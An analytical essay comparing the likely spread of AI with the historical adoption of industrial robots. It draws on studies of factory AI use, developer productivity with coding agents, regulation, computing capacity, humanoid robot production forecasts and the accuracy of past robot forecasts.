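Cost was a leading obstacle to AI in factories before ChatGPT. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants, that 22.8% of US manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021. Plants most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers, the same two reasons that US firms without robots gave most often. But much industrial AI of that period had to be trained for a particular job, such as spotting defects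 in photographs of a product. That training is a large fixed cost that chatbot users don't pay.

### The life of existing equipment

A factory with a working conventional lathe had a good reason to delay buying a numerically controlled one. A firm can usually use generative AI over the internet with the computers it already has, so it has nothing to scrap. It can also give every employee access on the same day, whereas factories replaced their machines a few at a time.

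Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access removes a delay, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. They write in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion" and give the example of OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these models first appeared in ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used them on any given day.

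Later evidence supports the other side. OpenAI's GPT-5 automatically switched to the slower kind of model when needed, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say this dramatically increased use. OpenAI had changed how a huge number of people used its models without requiring them to learn anything. Machine-tool makers could not do this with lathes they had already sold.

Old software and poorly organised data are harder to get around than old hardware. In McElheran and colleagues' survey, plants with cloud computing and predictive analytics were more likely to use AI, while older on-site computer systems did not predict AI use. This is only a correlation, and some plants may be more inclined to buy any new technology. But it fits the history of the mainframe, where old software also slowed the switch. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century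 technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

### The range of tasks

Robots could do only a narrow range of tasks, which limited how widely they could be adopted. A robot cell built to weld one part needs new fixtures and programming before it can weld another, and it cannot do office work. The same AI model can summarise a contract and write a program, and the user changes the task by typing a different request.

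A model can also improve without anyone reinstalling it. The best evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Among developers who started using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, within three weeks of its release, the agent's effect on output levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. Early users of an older autocomplete tool, whose underlying model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. This suggests that the later gains came mainly from the better model rather than from practice.

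Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) found similar jumps in AI use. For *Who is using AI to code?*, they trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (the small self-contained blocks that make up a program) in Python code. AI's share of functions rose abruptly after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reached about 30% among US developers at the end of 2024. The number of installed robots never rose that quickly after a new product's release, because each factory had to buy and install the machines.

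Narayanan and Kapoor agree that newer methods need less work for each new task, and language models have made it easy to build a translation program, for example. But they argue that this doesn't hold where mistakes have serious consequences and developers can't simulate the real world. There, they describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system can do a task in a demonstration long before anyone can depend on it. Driverless cars took more than two decades of testing because developers couldn't safely let the cars learn from their mistakes at full scale. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each one.

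A model's limits are also harder to see than a robot's. Buyers know that a welding robot can't stitch shoes. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's ability, but did substantially worse on tasks outside it. Current models can do far more than GPT-4 could in 2023, but users still have to find the limits of each new release.

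### Bottlenecks after adoption

AI agents have spread furthest in software, so it is a good place to look for delays after a technology arrives. Demirer and colleagues measured how AI tools changed each stage of a developer's work, from writing code to releasing a finished version. They compared each new user with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

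| Change after 21 to 30 weeks | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

When agents that work on their own are added, all the tools together increase commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Software output increases less than code output because people still have to review changes, fit them together and decide what to publish.

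Some of the measured effect may reflect busy periods, since developers who started using Docker, a coding tool without AI, also made 23% more commits in the long run. The figure for releases is less certain than the one for commits because most developers publish too few releases to include. It also varies by agent, from 29% for users of Claude Code to roughly zero for users of two other agents.

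Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If human work stays the same, their estimates imply:

y = (0.75 × x^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here x is the output of the previous stage and y is the output of the current one, each as a multiple of its level before AI. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula gives 54% more files. Applying the formula to that result gives 30% more commits, and continuing through to the last stage gives 9.1% more releases, close to the 10% measured.

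If a tool could write unlimited code, x^−3 would be zero and the number of files would rise by 59%, but releases would still rise by less than 10%. Once a tool has tripled the amount of code, writing more has almost no further effect unless the later stages also speed up.

Agents do seem to speed up some steps other than writing code. If the agents in the table had only written code, the formula would predict 20% more pull requests and about 9% more releases, but the actual increases were 65% and 20%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later steps as the tools improve. Their data on new users end in December 2025, and newer agents may have moved it further.

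Users can be a bottleneck too. Demirer and colleagues tracked four large app marketplaces and found that most had more new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not increase. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people needed more time to find them.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues found that heavier AI use was associated with lower productivity at first in factories that adopted AI before generative AI became common. A one-standard-deviation increase in their index of AI use was associated with 1.33% less output for the same inputs. They also tried to isolate the causal effect by studying plants whose decision to adopt depended on having people with AI skills. The estimated productivity loss among those plants was about 44%, but this is weak evidence about firms that were already well prepared.

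In their J-curve account, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson attribute a dip like this to statistics that miss hidden investment. McElheran and colleagues found signs that the losses were also real. Plants using more AI built up stocks of unfinished goods, bought industrial robots and cut jobs. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as close monitoring of production.

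The plants that survived the dip did better later. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. These growth figures cover only surviving plants, and the length of the dip is unknown because the data don't record when each plant adopted AI. The Japanese company that installed robots went through a similar dip.

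Evidence of a similar dip for generative AI is weak. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) studied US banks and dated adoption from the first mention of generative AI in their financial filings. Adopters' returns on assets were about 0.1 percentage points below those of comparable banks just before that date and 0.3 points above in the quarter of the first mention. The paper interprets this as a J-curve, with banks paying for preparation before they adopt. But the adopters' results were already diverging before the first mention, and generative AI is very unlikely to have transformed a bank within three months. Banks may have started to talk about AI when business improved.

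### Can agents shorten this stage?

Switching from mainframes to newer systems took so long partly because companies had to rewrite their programs. AI agents are good at writing programs, so they could plausibly reduce that work a great deal. This would not necessarily make it faster to retrain staff, agree on new responsibilities or test a system while customers depend on it.

Suppose a switch takes 24 months, half for software and half for everything else. If agents finish the software in one month, the switch takes 13 months, which is less than twice as fast. To finish in three months, they would also have to cut everything else from 12 months to two. Alexander expects very capable AI to do much of that too. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the remaining obstacles lie outside the technology, in law, institutions and relations between people, so better technical design can't remove them.

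They add that faster work doesn't always produce more of what people want. If lawyers on both sides of a case can draft documents faster, each side may file more, and the case may take just as long. AI also often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick.

Competition, by contrast, encourages adoption. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that firms may feel unable to pass up even small gains when their rivals adopt AI. Robot buyers also faced competitors, and Mansfield's model already includes that pressure, so competition alone is no reason to expect AI to spread faster than robots did.

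There is little direct evidence on whether agents speed up their own adoption. The increase in releases among developers is the best sign that they do, but software firms have unusually tidy digital records and staff who understand the tools. One sign that they don't is that in 2025 OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. The economist Daron Acemoglu made a very low forecast of AI's effect on productivity in 2024. In October 2026 he said that agents had arrived sooner than expected but that adoption in production remained slow, according to an updated version of *The Tragedy of Productivity*.

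Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which in 2025 they thought was far off. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Researchers are still involved, and faster progress in a laboratory may not lead to faster change in an insurance office. But self-improving AI is now much less remote than it was in 2025.

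### Reliability, liability and rules

Very few firms told the Census Bureau that laws or safety concerns had limited their use of robots. Industrial robots can injure workers, but they don't diagnose patients or decide who gets a loan. AI can do both, so it is subject to rules that mostly didn't apply to industrial robots.

Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because developers find it hard to predict how a complex model will fail. A widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing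 it had partly relied on doctors having already spotted the illness. Simple methods may also persist because they cost less and are nearly as accurate, so their survival doesn't prove that safety is the cause.

Regulators can restrict AI over particular failures even when its average record is good. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, as Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* The cars kept running on city streets, with more than half a million rides a week, so the ban only narrowed their use.

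In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI (Education Week, September 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. One difference from industrial robots is that students can start using AI without the school buying anything, so a school that wants to wait has to forbid it.

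Professional work can also change slowly without a ban. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly do better within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasts still show radiology growing for decades, although nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. This is stronger evidence against rapid job losses than against rapid adoption, since radiologists could use AI on every scan and keep their jobs.

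Alexander calls regulation "a very strong argument" for a long delay and thinks it accounts for almost all of the chance of a gap longer than ten years. The two sides agree most on this point. But rules apply very unevenly. A hospital needs approval for a diagnostic tool, while its marketing department can use a chatbot to write a leaflet. Regulation should therefore limit how deeply some industries use AI more than it limits the overall share of users.

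### Computing power

A factory that bought a robot owned it and could run it day and night, whereas AI users depend on data centres they share with many others. If demand for AI agents grows faster than the supply of chips, prices could rise or suppliers could ration use, which would slow adoption even at firms ready for it.

The supply of AI computing power is growing quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026), it estimates that capacity to run agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but expects that pace to slow.

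At these rates, computing capacity is growing fast enough to support much wider use of chatbots. If people use AI for 5% of their working hours, using it for all of them would take 20 times as much computing at the same intensity. Capacity would grow that much in about two years at 4.6-fold annual growth, or in a little over three at 2.5-fold. Agents could need more than this, because one worker can run several at once and leave them working overnight. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028 and lists it among the reasons AI progress might slow. More efficient models would ease a shortage, though cheaper AI also encourages people to use more of it.

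### The causes compared

The ratings below compare AI in late 2026 with industrial robots. If agents learn to do more of the reorganising, the rating for complementary investment is the most likely to change.

| Cause of delay | For AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outlay and price | Weaker | Strong: a given performance gets about 13 times cheaper each year, though fees are only part of a project's cost |
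| Low wages | Weaker | Limited: follows from falling prices, but use still rises with national income |
| Long life of old equipment | Absent for hardware, weaker for software and data | Fairly strong: AI runs on existing computers, but plants with newer digital systems adopt more |
| Narrow range of tasks | Weaker | Strong: one model does many tasks, and developers' output rose when the model improved |
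| Cost of integration | Absent for chatbots, about equal for industrial AI | Moderate: plants named cost as a leading barrier in 2021 |
| Complementary investment | About equal | Fairly strong: 180% more commits but 30% more releases, and early losses in factories |
| Shortage of skills | Weaker for chatbots, about equal for industrial AI | Limited: plants named expertise as a barrier, after cost and lack of a use |
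| Reliability, liability and rules | Stronger | Moderate: restrictions on driverless cars, schools and medical tools, with few equivalents for robots |
| Supply of computing power | Stronger | Limited: robots had no close equivalent, and supply is growing fast |

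## How fast could AI spread where it needs robots?

AI that writes or codes can spread as fast as people sign up for it, but AI that welds, carries or cleans needs robots that someone has to build. Past adoption of industrial robots is therefore a better guide to how fast AI will spread in physical work than in office work. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could make between 1.5 and 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Others think a billion a year is possible within five years, or that robots could build more robots and double their number every year. In 2026 manufacturers will probably ship a little over 50,000 humanoids, most of them for entertainment, research and data collection.

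### Current output

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how many robots of five types the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
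| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The robotic arms are the industrial robots discussed in earlier sections. IFR has since put their 2025 installations slightly higher, at over 600,000. Doubling in eight years means growth of about 9% a year.

Humanoids are shaped roughly like people, so they could in principle work wherever people do. Extending their six-month doubling time to 2031 gives about 75 million, but Denain and Rivière put little trust in that figure. Doubling output from a few hundred robots is much easier than doubling it from half a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable because customers use them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers have also cut quadruped prices to less than a tenth of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges.

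### What happens when demand surges

These trends reflect what today's robots can do. To estimate how fast output could grow if robots could suddenly do most manual work, Denain and Rivière looked at wars and other emergencies in which demand for a complex product jumped. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year, so 1.25 means 25% growth. The last column divides the later factor by the earlier one.

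| Product | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

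Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a surge in demand multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They suppose that the surge comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months, a growth factor of 2.52 a year. The surge would raise that factor to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, output would reach 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, close to their own range of 10 to 30 million.

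The estimate depends heavily on which cases are used. The 1.4 to 2.2 range leaves out drones, the only robots in the table, whose ratio of 1.2 would give about 5 million humanoids a year. Wartime governments could also order car makers to build tanks, but no government is likely to order them to build humanoids in peacetime. On the other hand, a machine that could replace most manual workers might attract far more money than any of these products did.

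### Factories and reducers

Denain and Rivière made a separate estimate based on what it takes to build a robot, starting with new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six to ten months.

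Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They base this on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory owned by the American company Agility. RoboFab makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, but its target is 10,000, and they assume it will reach 60% of that. No humanoid factory of that size has yet done so. They also expect the plants to need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at that ratio 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000, though large plants should need fewer people per square foot.

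The scarcest parts are precision reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. In Denain and Rivière's reference design, six are planetary, which carry the load in joints such as the hips, and four are cycloidal, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. The supply of either type limits output to 500,000 humanoids of this design a year, even if humanoid makers get the entire supply.

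Making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms that making computer chips does, so suppliers can expand. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, enough for about 2 million humanoids a year, and think a surge in demand could multiply it by 10 to 30, enough for 5 to 15 million. More dexterous hands would reduce the number of humanoids that this output could supply. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 powered joints in each hand, and if other makers follow, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

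Other parts would run short soon afterwards. Known world output of torque sensors, which measure the force in a joint, would supply only 1.25 million humanoids, so making 10 million would take eight times that output. Manufacturers outside China may face tighter limits because, according to Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026), China will require export licences for robot joints from 29 December 2026.

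### Why the two estimates differ

Denain and Rivière conclude from an analysis of factories and parts that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Their estimate based on past emergencies was higher, at 10 to 30 million.

Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from a one-year difference in when full-speed growth starts. The estimate from past emergencies assumes that output grows at full speed from the end of 2027, while the estimate from parts assumes that manufacturers spend much of 2028 building factories. With two years of growth instead of three, the same wartime rates give 2.5 to 6 million. The supply of reducers then sets an upper limit.

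The lower estimate could be too cautious, because wartime manufacturers also had to build and convert factories. Their growth rates probably include some of that delay already, so subtracting another year may count part of it twice.

In Kahneman's curriculum story, the record of similar projects gave a slower forecast than the team's own plan. Here the record gives the faster forecast, probably because it includes only emergencies in which production rose.

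Even if manufacturers made 10 million humanoid robots a year, the world's physical work would take a long time to change. If each robot lasted three years, there would never be more than 30 million in use, while billions of people do physical jobs. Buyers would also have to fit the robots into their operations, and this integration has often cost more than the robot itself.

### Converting the car industry

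In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), the writer Benjamin Todd reached a much higher figure by assuming that car makers would switch to making robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kg in total at 1,500 kg each. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg. If factories could produce half that total weight in robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years.

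Todd expects enormous demand for robots because they should become very cheap. He assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 and that its price falls by 20% each time output doubles. Ten doublings would bring the price down to about $10,000. Spread over three years of continuous work, that is about 40 cents an hour, and he expects the total cost, including maintenance, electricity and computing, to fall below a dollar an hour. His forecast depends on robots that can truly replace human workers, which he says today's robots can't do.

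Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Todd converted car production to robots by weight, which gives more than nine robots for each car. Denain and Rivière used floor space and estimated that a humanoid factory would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, compared with about 0.1 cars for a car factory. On that basis, converting all the world's car factories would yield roughly 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. A billion humanoids would also need 2,000 times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers, which car factories don't make.

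The growth rate would also exceed any among Denain and Rivière's cases. Going from Todd's starting figure of 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year in five years means multiplying output by ten every year. Synthetic rubber, the fastest case in Denain and Rivière's table, grew 4.65-fold a year, and that industry still took four years to build.

One reader objected that Todd had treated the factory as the bottleneck, when it is usually the suppliers. The reader pointed out that car plants depend on regions of parts makers, and that humanoids would need joints made to much finer tolerances and time to calibrate each robot. The reader expected scaling up to take 20 years. Todd acknowledges that a shortage of some part, such as a sensor, could hold production back, and that without the car factories it would take about 17 years of yearly doubling to reach a billion. But he guesses that superintelligent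 AI could make the process two to ten times faster, which would cut the 17 years to between two and nine.

### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly set aside the possibility that robots could build more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, is about that possibility. It argues that AI would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over all physical labour, including making robots, and their number could grow exponentially without more human workers.

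Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. One starts from American manufacturers, whose 2022 output was worth a little under half as much as their buildings and equipment. If all that output had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Forethought expects abundant AI management to cut this to a year or less.

The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock under expert AI direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months. Including the cost of building new factories raises the estimate to one or two years, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Replacing expensive human engineers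 and managers with AI lowers it to about a year.

Growth could then speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Forethought thinks the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each, so the number of robots would multiply by 512 in a little over five years. If the first three doublings took three years each, the same increase would take nearly 16 years. Both examples fall within Forethought's range, since its main text suggests an initial doubling time of about a year and its appendix ends with "a few years".

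The argument holds only if robots can do every physical task in their own supply chain and there is plenty of capable AI to direct them. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, the number of available workers could limit growth. The factory estimate also leaves out the mines, power stations and transport that manufacturers depend on, and it counts food and medicine factories as if they could make machinery. Forethought ignores resource limits for simplicity and acknowledges that one slow-growing type of equipment could hold back everything else.

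A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is more sceptical and expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. The speaker compares this to Waymo, which has working driverless cars but still needs years to build enough of them to replace most taxis and to get them approved.

Forethought and Epoch AI disagree less than you would think from their numbers. Denain and Rivière agree that robots building robots would eventually be crucial, but think this would matter only once many robots were already at work. Tesla and the American start-up Figure AI plan to use robots on their production lines, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, but that is still far from robots making their own reducers.

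### Humanoids in late 2026

Humanoid robot output has so far kept up most of its early pace. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and expected more than 50,000 for the year. Modern Robotics reports another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the total to more than 38,000 by the end of September. Growth from 16,000 in 2025 to 50,000 in 2026 would mean a doubling time of about seven months.

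Other counts differ widely. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that IFR put 2025 sales at only about 7,000, but IFR counted only robots taller than 140 cm and intended for commercial or professional use. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a claim in a Chinese industry report that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly twice Counterpoint's figure for the whole world.

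Few humanoids do productive work. In 2025 only about 10% were in real-world use, mostly in small trials, according to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026). IFR counted around 7,000 humanoids sold that year, and buyers wanted most of them to help develop AI models, CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026) reports. IFR adds that humanoids often need a person to control them remotely and that industrial users still lack a strong business case for them.

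The share going to factories is rising from a low level. Counterpoint Research found that 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses, together about 4,000 robots. Factories install about 75 times as many ordinary industrial robots in half a year. Another 19% of shipments went to service and guidance jobs, such as greeting customers, and over 60% to entertainment, research and producing training data. AgiBot, the largest maker, says it has sold more than 20,000 robots and that over 1,000 work in Chinese factories.

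Market forecasts are well below even Denain and Rivière's lower range, because they don't assume a sudden leap in what robots can do. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of about 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, and the research firm Omdia expects more than a million by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). Investors have also become more cautious. Modern Robotics reports that monthly investment in the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October.

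## How well do adoption curves forecast, and what do they give for AI?

Early growth rates predicted robot numbers fairly well a few years ahead but poorly beyond that. If Japan's robot numbers had kept growing as they did in the early 1980s, the country would have had more robots per worker in 1990 than it has now. Recent AI forecasts have instead been too low. A logistic curve fitted to the Census Bureau's survey figures reaches half of US firms using AI at about the end of 2028, but curves that reach half later, or never, fit almost as well.

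### Extending Japan's growth

Tani thought that the shared growth rate of 47% a year, together with each country's lag, would help predict future robot numbers. Japan, the leading country, had 75.3 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 1985. At 47% a year, it would have had 517 by 1990, more than the 446 that IFR reports for 2024. It would have had about 3,550 by 1995, or more than one robot for every three employees, and more than two robots per employee by 2000.

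The 1985 and 2024 figures count slightly different machines, but this explains very little of the error. Without Tani's variable-sequence robots, the trend passes 446 in 1991 instead of 1990.

The predicted total number of robots was also too high. A density of 517 robots per 10,000 employees works out to about 640,000 robots, based on the 12.35 million manufacturing employees Japan had in 1985. The whole world had at most 500,000 in 1990, and Japan had only 450,500 in 2024, according to The Robot Report's *IFR* (2025).

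The exponential trend was far too high within five years because exponential growth has no ceiling. Tani's data end while robots were still rare, when an exponential and the lower part of a logistic curve look much alike. Growth in Japan's stock was already slowing, though, from 52% in 1982 to 38% in 1985. A forecaster who noticed this could have drawn a logistic curve through the stocks of 1981, 1983 and 1985, but its ceiling would have been about 286,000 robots, and Japan now has over 50% more than that.

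Tani (1987), in *Future Penetration of Advanced Industrial Robots in the Japanese Manufacturing Industry*, made forecasts using a model that replaced the fixed trend with three relationships. First, the price of a robot falls by 9.6% each time total production to date doubles. Second, factories choose how many robots to use per worker by comparing that price with wages. Tani estimated that a 10% fall in the price of robots relative to wages raises the number of robots per worker by about 45%. Third, the growth of manufacturing output determines how much work there is to do.

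This makes the forecast extremely sensitive to wages. The model gave Japan 117,500 advanced robots in 1995 if wages stayed flat and 1,184,000 if they rose by 4% a year. Higher wages lead factories to buy more robots, which makes robots cheaper and leads factories to buy still more. Japan actually had just under 390,000 robots of all types at the end of 1995, which was within the range, but the range was too wide for planning a factory. The model is still useful for showing where the uncertainty came from. Changing the growth of output made little difference, so a forecaster in 1987 would have done best to study wages.

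### Other forecasts of robots

Haustein and Maier (1981), in *The Diffusion of Flexible Automation and Robots*, tried to estimate the upper limit of robot adoption in advance by calculating how many jobs robots could in principle do. They used the number of production workers, the share of workplaces that suited robots, the number of shifts and the number of jobs one robot replaces. They then projected how quickly robots would take over those jobs. Three versions gave growth in US robots of 57%, 36.3% and 22.9% a year up to 1985. They called the first "certainly an overestimation" and found the second more reasonable. By Tani's count, the actual rate was 43%.

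They also collected forecasts from others, including the consultancy Arthur D. Little. Two years later, *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, by the economists Hunt and Hunt (1983), forecast the number of robots in the United States in 1990 and compared its figure with one from the Robot Institute of America, the industry's trade association. The table also includes two recent forecasts of worldwide installations, one from IFR and one from the consultancy Deloitte.

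| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haustein and Maier | US robots grow 36.3% a year, 1980–85 | 43% | Too low |
| Arthur D. Little | US robots grow 50% a year, 1980–85 | 43% | Too high |
| Forecast for Japan in Haustein and Maier | Japanese robots grow 71.9% a year, 1980–85 | 46% | Too high |
| International Resources Development | US robots grow 11–14% a year, 1980–90 | Passed the 1990 level by 1984 | Too low |
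| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 US robots in 1990 | About 33,000 (rough estimate) | Probably too high |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 US robots in 1990 | About 33,000 (rough estimate) | Too high |
| IFR | 575,000 installations in 2025 | 603,000 | Too low |
| Deloitte | About 500,000 installations in 2025 | 603,000 | Too low |

The estimate of 33,000 assumes that American robot density grew steadily from 10 per 10,000 employees in 1985 to 69 in 2004. Growth was probably less regular, so the low end of Hunt and Hunt's range may have been nearly right. But the United States took roughly 14 years longer than forecast to reach the high end. It had about 14 million manufacturing employees in 2004, so a density of 69 means just under 100,000 robots.

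Hunt and Hunt were more sceptical than most at the time, but their forecast still seems to have been too high. They wrote partly to correct popular predictions, such as one that the country would have 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. That would have meant ten technicians per robot, since even the most optimistic people in the industry expected only 150,000 robots. Hunt and Hunt argued that factories change gradually, and assumed growth of 30% to 40% a year for eight years, which was less than Tani's rate.

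Experts were also too optimistic about where robots would work. Participants in the Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 workshop generally agreed that many settings would probably use robots heavily by the end of the decade. In 1993, fewer than one in ten plants in the main US metal and machinery industries had even the most common type of robot. Some computer scientists had estimated that, with enough research money, they could within the decade market a robot that could move freely through unfamiliar surroundings and do many different tasks with little reprogramming. In 2026, humanoid robots often still need a remote human operator.

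Forecasters in a planned economy did no better, even though planners could direct investment. Haustein and Maier compared East German forecasts from 1971 with outcomes by 1980. The automated share of industrial equipment had grown much more slowly than expected. The share of workers operating automated equipment was slightly above the forecast, but was still only about 14% when half of all equipment, by value, was automated.

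IFR's forecast for 2025 was about 5% too low, even though The Robot Report published it as late as 25 September 2025. Deloitte had assumed that installations would stay flat at 500,000 in 2025 and 2026, then rise to a million a year by 2030. IFR now expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If it is right about 2029, installations would have to rise by 24% in 2030 to reach Deloitte's million.

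Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, predicted in 2019 that robots could displace 20 million manufacturing jobs by 2030. In *AI and robots in 2025*, Lambert (2024) concludes that the firm was right about rapid adoption in factories and underestimated the pace of disruption. Lambert is a director of the firm and gives no figures for jobs lost, so the review is a weak test of the forecast. A rough calculation suggests that 20 million is too high. The world's robot stock rose by about 2.5 million from 2018 to 2025. If it rises by as much again by 2030, each of the 5 million added robots would have to displace four jobs for the forecast to come true. Haustein and Maier reported that an industrial robot replaced between 1.4 and three workers.

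Forecasts for five years or less were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Most forecasts for a decade or more were too high, although International Resources Development's was much too low, and so was the trend in numerically controlled machine tools before cheap computers arrived. These forecasts are not a random sample, since people tend to remember and quote the dramatic ones. The long-range forecasts that failed all assumed a constant growth rate, but the real rate changed, and nobody in 1983 could have predicted the Japanese slump of the 1990s by extending a curve.

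### Forecasts of AI

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked about 18 months of them and found that superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic.

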